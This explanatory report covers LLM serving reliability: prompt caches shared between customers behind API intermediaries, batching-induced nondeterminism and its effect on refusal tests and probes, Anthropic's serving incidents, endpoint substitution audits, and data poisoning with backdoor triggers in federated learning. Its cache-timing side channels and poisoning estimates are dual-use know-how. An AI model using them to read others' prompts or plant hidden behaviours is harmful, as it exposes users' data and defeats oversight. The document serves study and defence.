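*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies how the timing signal becomes less reliable when many requests compete for the same machine, which earlier work had not measured directly. A busy test server can therefore hide this leak, as a quiet one did in the Heartbleed challenge.

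The nine providers where Gu and colleagues detected no caching may have had none, or may have had caching that timing could not reveal. DeepSeek had caching of this second kind, and it is unclear how many of the other eight did. At least seven of the 17 providers had a global cache, but the audit cannot establish an upper limit.

### What providers document now

Most of the providers discussed here now state how they separate customers' caches. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions, at least for its standard in-memory cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company separates caches by organisation and, on most platforms, also by workspace, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud it separates them only by organisation. Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account on its ordinary shared service and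 gives timing attacks as a reason.

Fahey's direct tests agree with these statements and found no sharing between accounts at any of the three providers. The Fireworks test rechecked a provider that had failed in 2024, and it could have found a problem, because the same timing test detected caching within a single account. The OpenAI test did not recheck the earlier failure, which was in the embedding model. Fahey tested a chat model, and chat models had already passed.

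Some providers have also started to help customers isolate their own users from one another. OpenAI recommends that an application attach a separate key to each user's requests, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing", and DeepSeek offers a similar setting. Both rely on the application's developer to know about the problem and use the setting.

### Customers who arrive through an intermediary

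Fahey mainly studied OpenRouter, a company that gives its customers access to many providers' models through a single account. By default, OpenRouter forwards customers' requests under its own credentials, so its many small customers look like one large customer to a provider.

Two OpenRouter accounts shared caches at all three providers. At Groq, every request that reported a count had reused the other account's prompt, and at OpenAI the figure was the 4.8% mentioned above. The sharing stopped when the customers used their own provider credentials, which suggests that the shared credentials were the cause. The providers had assumed that everyone using the same credentials trusts one another. OpenRouter's customers could therefore be wrong about their own isolation even after reading the providers' documentation, which was accurate.

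Fahey told OpenRouter about this in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report, but Sun and colleagues still found the sharing in the summer of 2026. They chose 28 models from OpenRouter's weekly rankings before testing, which protects against picking only the models that leak. Accounts could read each other's caches on at least one route for 12 of the models. One tested route showed no sharing, 11 models gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested.

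The many inconclusive results are a strength of the design. In each trial, the researchers had the first account repeat its own prompt after the second account had tried it. If even the first account got no benefit from the cache, they counted the trial as inconclusive rather than as evidence of isolation. A provider like DeepSeek in 2024, whose caching the test could not detect, would have produced inconclusive results. The researchers also relied on reported token counts, which avoids most of the problems with timing.

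The researchers then looked for the step at which customers stop being isolated from one another. They found that five open-source programs that companies use to run intermediary services all let one customer read another's cache when the customers shared a credential, whether the model provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the programs gave each customer a separate credential by default. One program isolated customers on its path to one model but not on its path to another. As with OpenAI's chat and embedding models, the product's name did not reliably show whether its users were isolated.

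A large intermediary can rarely give every customer a separate credential. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI does not let a customer simply buy additional organisations. An intermediary with more customers than these limits allow has to group some of them together or send the provider a label identifying the customer behind each request.

Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go* that a provider whose customers share a cache cannot prevent leaks just by delaying fast answers until they look like slow ones, because the time saved on one request also lets the requests waiting behind it start sooner. They also prove that whenever customers can notice a benefit from one another's prompts, they can learn something about those prompts. A provider that wants no leak at all can therefore keep the savings for itself but cannot pass them on to customers.

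Isolation need not cost much, however. Many prompts start with public instructions and tool descriptions that are the same for everyone and reveal little, so an intermediary can share that part among customers and separate them only where private text begins. Sun and colleagues estimated from records of real requests that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

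## Why the same question gets different answers from the same model

Language models often give different answers to the same question, even under a setting that should prevent this. This happens because customers who share a provider's computers can change the wording of one another's answers, even if the provider keeps their caches separate. The effect doesn't reveal anything about one customer to another.

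To write an answer, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software then usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gets different answers, although the model is a fixed set of numbers and should do the same calculation each time. This happens with companies' services and when people run open models themselves with vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for inference (running a trained model to produce an answer).

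Engineers correctly observed that the same model can give different answers to the same question, and they attributed this to the way parallel hardware works. In September 2025, a test a few lines long showed that their explanation was partly wrong.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

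Language models often use the bfloat16 number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the total is about 1.008 in one order and exactly 1 in another. In a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, both orders give the same result.

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a model's sums among many cores working in parallel. According to the common explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding errors differ each time. Yuan and colleagues wrote that parallel operations "can yield different results based on execution order", and that thread scheduling determines this order. On OpenAI's forum, someone replying to *Run same query many times* attributed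 the variation that remains at temperature zero to "GPU floating point math".

### A multiplication repeated a thousand times

Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He multiplied two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices of random bfloat16 numbers on a GPU and repeated the multiplication 1,000 times. Each repetition involves about four million sums of 2,048 products, spread over many cores. If the order of arrival affected the rounding, at least some of the results should have changed, but all of them matched to the last bit.

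GPU cores add numbers in order of arrival only if the programmer uses an atomic add, which is rarely needed. When there are many sums to do, each core can do a whole one by itself, and when there are few, several cores can share a sum and combine their partial results in a fixed order. Horace He reports that inference typically involves no atomic adds.

The common explanation spread even though NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, had documented much of this years earlier. A user in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* quotes the manual, in which NVIDIA promises that its matrix library will produce the same bits on every run as long as the software version and GPU type stay the same.

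### How other customers' requests change the arithmetic

A busy server gathers waiting requests into a batch and processes them together, because this uses the GPU more efficiently than handling them one at a time. The batch size therefore depends on traffic.

Horace He multiplied a row of numbers by a large matrix, first on its own and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's results differed by up to 1,669 between the two calculations, even though, mathematically, the other rows don't affect them. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds terms as large as a million that mostly cancel out. The discrepancy isn't random, because running the program again on the same set-up reproduces it.

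The batch size affects how the GPU divides up the work. With hundreds of rows, every core has its own sum to compute. With one row, most cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between them, which changes the order of addition. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right gets 1000, but if a second core adds the two fours separately, the total is 1010.

Standard inference software is usually not batch-invariant, meaning that the result for one request can depend on what else is in the batch. Given the same set of requests, the server would return the same answers, but each customer controls only their own request. The answer therefore seems to them to vary at random, although it depends on other people's traffic. Horace He adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem, so GPUs alone cannot explain it.

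### One prompt, 1,000 answers

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

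A difference in the last digit can change a word only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one word differs, the model is continuing two different texts, which may become very different.

In the second half of the experiment, the team replaced the operations that add numbers with batch-invariant versions, which add in the same order however many requests there are. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is stronger evidence than the multiplication test because removing the suspected cause removed the effect, but the experiment covered only one prompt and one model.

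In a test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took about 62% longer than standard vLLM.

In a blog entry with the same title as the original post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he had believed the common explanation "like many others" and found the case against it convincing.

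### What survives of the old explanation

The old explanation was right that rounding is the underlying cause and that the order of addition matters, but wrong about what changes the order. Atomic adds do cause variation in some other calculations, and NVIDIA describes a summation mode whose total differs slightly on every run. They matter mainly in training. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes removing them from the step that calculates how to adjust the model. They sometimes occur in inference too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists one that its developers had to replace in the code for LoRA, a method of customising models.

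A rival theory was closer to the truth. GPT-4 was thought to be a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A contributor to the forum thread *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set* suggested that tokens from different requests compete for places in those sub-networks, so an answer would depend on the whole batch. *DiFR* (2025) still lists this as an additional cause in such models. It can't be the main cause, though, because answers from models without experts also vary, and answers from Qwen3-235B, which is a mixture of experts, stopped varying once the arithmetic was batch-invariant.

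Yuan and colleagues already had evidence of the batch effect. They ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and the answers differed. Their remedy was to do the arithmetic in 32 bits, which helps under either explanation because it makes the rounding errors much smaller.

### Tests that assume repeatable answers

A safety tester who believed the old explanation might run a prompt 1,000 times on a private machine, get the same answer each time and conclude that the model is stable. But if the machine handles one request at a time, the batch size is always one, so the repetitions don't test how the model behaves on a busy service. Cloudflare's engineers were similarly misled about Heartbleed by testing on a quiet server.

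Average scores on large tests change little. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of load. With SGLang's standard settings, the load alone changed the final answer on 33 problems, but the number of correct answers changed by only four because the changes mostly cancelled out. Scores on small tests vary more. Yuan and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across their 12 set-ups, which is less than three of the contest's 30 questions. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

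Safety tests often depend on individual answers, such as whether a model refuses a particular harmful request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often these answers change because of batching, in which a server processes several requests together. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that 0.51% of safety results changed. A reviewer then read 63 of the cases scored as changed and found that only 17 were genuine. Most of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or one in 600, though it rests on a single reviewer's judgement.

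Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases on one GPU system. Standard vLLM changed the result in 22, and its batch-invariant mode changed none. These findings, from different models and prompts, support Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. Across 15 models, the changes went from compliance to refusal about twice as often as the reverse (159 against 81), so batching does not seem to make models less safe in general. The problem for testers is more that a dangerous answer or a refusal seen once may not recur when someone repeats the test.

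Some companies also monitor models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse or deception. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and checked whether their classifications changed with the batch size or number format. When the probes were applied to the same prompt, only 0.076% of classifications changed. But in bfloat16, changing the batch size alone changed the generated text within 20 tokens in 25% of cases, and where the text had diverged, 12.9% of classifications changed because the probes were reading different answers. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size didn't change the text. The probes were trained to detect spam and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, so the rates for real safety monitors may differ.

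Kadadekar advises testing refusals with the same software and batch settings as the real service. Outsiders can't see those settings, but they can at least repeat the test at busy and quiet times. Yuan and colleagues recommend running the test many times with random sampling and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if only one run is practical. These steps don't replace checking for larger problems, such as a fault at the provider that makes answers worse.

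### Adoption, cost and exceptions

SGLang's developers added a deterministic mode within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At first, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models or models spread over more than two GPUs. vLLM has a similar mode, which was still in beta in late 2026 and whose tested models include several mixtures of experts. Both modes are off by default, so a customer can't assume that a service uses them. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now identifies varying batch sizes as the main source of nondeterminism.

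Laboratories have wanted reproducible answers mostly for the sake of training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another adjusts the model according to how good they were. If the two programs round differently, the adjustment is calculated for a slightly different model from the one that produced the answers. In a training run at Thinking Machines Lab, performance collapsed partway through, but training was smooth when the two programs' results matched exactly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes achieving the same exact match with the training software TorchTitan. DeepSeek built batch-invariant arithmetic into both training and inference for its V4 models, and reports little loss of speed.

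The new modes don't work everywhere. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared a model's raw scores for the next token while varying the batch, how the software divided the prompt, and whether it reused cached work. They also compared text the model had generated token by token with the same text supplied all at once. The table gives the number of exact matches out of 784 for two models. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative versions of one step in the calculation.

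| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, standard | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |

Someone who had tested only Llama with vLLM would have thought the problem solved. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues say a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Their comparison is also strict, since most differences in the last bit never change a word. One cause they found was software that chose its method based on the longest text in the batch, so other requests in the batch could still affect a result. They also found that prompt caching can change the numbers as well as the speed. With vLLM's standard settings, only 3 of 14 comparisons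 between cached and uncached prompts matched on either model.

The main objection to removing this variation has been that doing so slows the model down. Gond and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, also trace the variation to batching, but they consider batch-invariant arithmetic too restrictive because it stops the GPU from adapting to its workload. Their system generates text the fast way. Then, only for requests that need consistent output, it checks the text against a fixed order of addition and redoes any tokens that differ. Xin and colleagues instead keep most of the fast methods and fix only the choices between them that depend on the batch. On two larger models spread over four GPUs, they measured delays of 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard for the built-in modes, and 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system. If these figures hold up elsewhere, speed will soon be a weak reason for leaving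 the variation in place.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to the goal of identical answers, and its title presents variability as essential to artificial cognition. The objection has some merit for safety testing. With the fix in place, Thinking Machines Lab would have seen the same answer about Feynman 1,000 times and would not have known that another was nearly as probable. A tester looking for rare harmful answers needs to see such alternatives, and can do so by raising the temperature.

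Even a batch-invariant system gives repeatable answers only on a fixed set-up. Results also change with the number of GPUs that share a model, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses. *DiFR* points out that real providers use a variety of GPUs and software, so two honest providers of the same model can give different answers. An auditor could therefore check a provider by rerunning a prompt and looking for an exact match only if both used identical equipment.

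## Whether the model being served is the model that was tested

Batching mostly changes the wording of an answer, not its quality. Other differences between services offering a model under the same name can be much larger. Researchers publish safety and quality results under that name, and readers tend to apply them to every endpoint (a network address where a provider accepts requests for a model) that uses it. Some researchers make the same assumption. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that benchmarks such as HELM test models through other companies' services, which may not run them as the developer released them.

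Anthropic has twice traced complaints about Claude to changes whose effects its own tests had missed. An outside audit has found that some open models, as served, answered differently from the weights their developer released. It is much less clear whether such differences make a model less safe.

### What lies between the weights and the user

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company that serves the model adds several layers, and any of them can change the answers:

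- Different chips do arithmetic differently, and a program called a compiler translates the model's software for each kind.
- A provider may quantise the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits to save memory.
- A routing system decides which server gets each request, and the servers may not all have the same configuration.
- Default settings control how randomly the model picks words, how strongly it avoids repeating itself and how long it reasons before answering.
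- A product built on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't normally see. It also decides how much of the earlier conversation the model gets to read.

Researchers who test the weights on their own machines miss all of the provider's layers. Testing through the API, the interface for software developers, covers most of those layers but misses whatever a finished product adds.

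### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, but they kept coming, and late in the month it started an investigation. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's report on the investigation, describes three separate faults that overlapped in time.

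From 5 August, Anthropic's routing system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens, which made the answers worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The share was much smaller for customers who bought access through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's.

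On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question could get an answer with Thai characters in the middle, or code could contain an obvious syntax error.

A workaround for an earlier problem had been hiding the third fault. In December 2024 engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose it. They added a workaround and later found an explanation. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. On 26 August 2025 the engineers deployed code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, because they believed they had solved the root cause. But removing it exposed a fault in the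 fast, approximate method the servers used to find the most probable tokens. That method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

This is close to a case of a wrong cause, since the engineers had correctly explained only part of the behaviour.

Some of the faults were much easier to isolate than others. Thai characters in an English answer are hard to mistake for chance variation, and Anthropic reversed the responsible change eight days after making it. For the fault in the approximate method, engineers wrote a short program that gave the right result on ordinary processors and the wrong one on TPUs. They had first seen the fault in Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet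 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The fault was difficult to isolate partly because it came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on. The misrouting lasted longest, and Anthropic corrected it on 4 September, a month after it began. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

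### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try them, and releases them to a small group first. It concluded that its evaluations had missed what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, and that it had relied too much on noisy tests.

A rough calculation shows how noisy the tests would have been. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right. Its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and this makes every one of those answers wrong, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Even in the worst hour, if misrouting made one in ten of the affected answers wrong instead of right, the score would fall by only 1.6 points.

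Users were better able to notice because the errors were concentrated. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next requests probably went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them would have had a whole session of poor answers while their colleagues had none, which also helps explain why the reports contradicted each other.

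An evaluation also can't detect misrouting unless it goes through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop more sensitive ones. Its privacy rules had made the investigation harder, because engineers could not freely read the conversations that had gone wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who thought the remedy relied too much on evaluations. He was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He had a point about the approximate method, because a test of that operation alone would not have had to detect a small dip in an average score, though it would still have needed the right batch size.

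Some users had suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making its models worse to cope with demand. Anthropic denied this during the incident and afterwards, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Quality had fallen, but as far as anyone can tell, Anthropic did not intend it. The details support the denial, since inserting Thai characters would not save computing power, but the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Users were partly right, because efforts to improve efficiency did contribute to the problem. Two of the three faults arose from optimisations meant to make the servers faster, and Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency when it replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

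### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. This time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API and the inference software were unaffected. The company had made three changes to the products around the model:

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
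| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper to resume | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| System prompt limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Because of the deletion bug, Claude kept working while gradually losing the record of why it had chosen its approach. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. They also used up their allowances faster, probably because the deletions kept breaking the match with the cached prompt, so the servers had to process more text from scratch.

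Anthropic had tested all of these changes. Its tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but it accepted them in exchange for shorter waits, a decision it later called the wrong tradeoff. Several weeks of testing the length limits showed no sign of harm, and the 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the deletion bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. An unrelated display change also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public release. Many staff also used a different version from the one customers had.

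Many users again suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, which left some of them feeling "gaslit". The postmortem contradicts the suspicion that Anthropic had weakened the model. It is weaker evidence against rationing, because less reasoning and shorter answers both save computing power, whatever the reason for them, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. But rationing is a poor explanation for the deletion bug if the bug made the servers process more text.

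Outsiders also had some evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of records from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms she reported match the causes that Anthropic later published, though the postmortem doesn't confirm everything she claimed. Dave Kennedy of the security firm TrustedSec told *Forbes* that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%, which is the effect of the length limits alone on a single evaluation.

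One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to Anthropic changing the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. The same objection applies to safety results. In April 2026, testing Opus 4.6 through the API would have given a researcher accurate results for the API but misleading ones for Claude Code. In August 2025 the API itself was affected. Users have also reported that Claude Code passes some tasks to the smaller Haiku model and shows this only in a detailed log, so the model the user selected may not do all of the work.

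### Comparing providers with the original weights

Outsiders can't check whether the Claude model being served matches its weights, because Anthropic doesn't publish them. They can check this for open-weight models, which many companies serve. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Providers have since replaced much of what they offered, so the results don't show what any company serves today.

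The researchers gave an endpoint the opening words of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten continuations of each. They also generated continuations from Meta's weights on their own machines, and counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same character in the same position. The distance between the endpoint and the original is then

distance = (agreement among the original's answers) + (agreement among the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two).

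If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If the averages were 10%, 16% and 11%, for example, the distance would be 0.04. For the smaller models, the researchers repeated the test with programming problems and general instructions.

The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version in at least half of ten repetitions. At a 1% rate, chance would account for about 0.3 failures among 31 endpoints, but 11 failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four.

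A failure shows that the answers differ, but not why. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. It might have been a different model, but its answers were also less varied than the original's, which a provider could cause by changing a sampling setting. Differences in text also don't translate directly into differences in quality. On the programming problems, the distance between two versions accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

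An altered model can also pass the test. In simulations with known alterations, the test typically detected about 77% of them, and a smaller share when it compared characters, as it had to with commercial services. Together AI, which had disclosed that it quantised models, passed every test. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded the company; the paper declares this and says that Together did not see the results before publication.) The 11 failures are therefore better read as a minimum.

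### Allowing for honest differences

A company may also answer only some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, whether or not it is deliberate. An auditor has to distinguish it from legitimate choices of settings, which providers often don't document.

*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that allows for such choices. It scores each answer by how surprising the words would be if the advertised model had written them. An unusual temperature or system prompt should raise or lower all the scores somewhat, so the test first adjusts for any shift they share. An occasional answer from another model should still stand out. The test counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above the expected score, and raises an alarm if there are more of them than the advertised model produces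 under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints for two recent models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They had classed the endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. In simulated audits of 200 requests, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, which was within the researchers' 10% limit. That limit is much looser than the one in 100 million that Gu and colleagues required before reporting a shared cache. Someone who audited all 26 endpoints once could expect up to two false alarms, so a single alarm is a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

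To measure how often the test detects substitution, the researchers mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the advertised one. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It did worst with an older Qwen model of the same size. With typical user settings, it detected that model 69% of the time when the model's answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform.

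These substitutions were simulated, so they can't show how many providers cheat, but the selection of endpoints gives some idea of how common open differences are. Of the 36 endpoints they could classify, the researchers set aside ten because those endpoints used weights compressed to about four bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The researchers had also found in earlier work that the model developer's own endpoint discouraged repeated words. It passed the new test only because they had included that setting among the legitimate ones, and a stricter audit would have wrongly indicated that the developer wasn't serving its own model.

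Customers of closed models can still compare a service's answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This might reveal a change that affects every request, such as a new system prompt. It would probably not have revealed the August 2025 misrouting in its early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were affected, because *API-TAIL* often missed substitutions of 5% even with the weights to compare against. External auditors also typically see only a fixed user interface and control neither the sampling nor the logs, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

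### Whether safety changes along with quality

The evidence so far is mainly about quality. Gao and colleagues compared text and programming scores, and the tests in *API-TAIL* used ordinary conversations, code and mathematics. Neither study measured whether an endpoint refused harmful requests as often as the original weights did. Anthropic's usual checks include safety evaluations. It reported that the evaluations it ran in 2025 had missed the faults, but it gave no separate safety results, so readers can't tell whether Claude's safety stayed the same or changed without the tests detecting it.

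A model's safety behaviour could change if it is served differently from how it was tested. Kadadekar found that batching alone occasionally reverses a refusal, and batching alters the arithmetic far less than quantisation does. If a model is about to refuse and the server drops its most probable token, the next most probable may begin a different kind of answer. Gao and colleagues also found that briefly training a small Llama model on 1,000 programming examples detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia passages, so a change made for one purpose can affect unrelated answers. But none of this establishes the size of the effect on safety, or even its direction. A damaged model might refuse more often, or be less capable of giving harmful help.

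A fault that affects few requests is also hard to catch with a safety test. Suppose a tester had sent 100 harmful prompts to Sonnet 4 in mid-August 2025, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server. The chance that none reached the wrong server would have been 0.992 to the 100th power, or about 45%. A tester using a separate copy of the model could not have found the problem, however many prompts they sent.

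At least one provider has deliberately introduced a safety-related difference between the model it serves and the model that was tested. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the document that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic limited how well the model could help with requests about developing frontier AI models, using methods such as altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, and chose not to show users when this happened. It estimated that 0.03% of developers were affected. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, objects that he can no longer tell a confused answer from a restricted one. Similarly, safety researchers who use the public service to measure how much a model could speed up AI research may be testing the restricted version, and would then underestimate what the model can do without the restrictions.

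## How much training data an attacker would need to control

A provider can serve exactly the weights the developer tested and still serve a compromised model if someone tampered with its training data, an attack called data poisoning. Developers train large models on billions of pages and pictures from the public internet, far more than anyone could check by hand. An attacker who adds material to this data can try to make the model worse in general or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor.

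Anyone writing a threat model for poisoning has to estimate how much of the data an attacker would need to control. Researchers have usually given a percentage, such as 25% of the participating devices or 0.1% of the text. A percentage implies that an attacker needs twice as much material when the developer collects twice as much data, and it doesn't show whether anyone could realistically control that much. Researchers have tested both points and found that some threats had been overestimated and others underestimated.

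### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, many devices train one model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to some of the devices, each device adjusts it using its own data, and the server combines the adjustments, usually by averaging them. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word. The server never sees the data, so an attacker who controls some of the devices can send back harmful adjustments.

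*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the assumptions in earlier research with conditions in deployed systems. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy had assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices, and that only 50 to 100 devices existed, all taking part in every round of training. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap device, buying them would cost over $6 billion.

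The researchers estimated that an attacker who can only alter the data on devices could realistically control at most 0.1% of them. They estimated a maximum of 0.01% for an attacker who breaks into the devices and sends whatever adjustments they like, which is still 100,000 phones out of a billion. They then simulated attacks on up to 34,000 devices, with the server choosing 25 or 50 for each round. The table gives the model's accuracy when the server simply averaged the adjustments.

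| Task | No attack | Altered data on 0.1% of devices | Altered adjustments from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures are approximate. For handwriting, the paper's detailed results give losses of about 5 and 2 percentage points instead of 2 and 10.

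Earlier researchers had argued that a single compromised device could stop a model from learning if the server used plain averaging. The attacks did less damage here mainly because the server in a large system rarely selects a compromised device. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, about 0.5% of rounds include one, or two or three rounds out of 500. If 25% were compromised, nearly every round would include several.

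But the earlier argument was partly right. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that under plain averaging, one altered adjustment can prevent all further learning. They also scored each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model ruined late in training would still score well. The case for robustness is much stronger when the server uses a basic defence, such as limiting the size of any single adjustment. With that limit, realistic attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three tasks.

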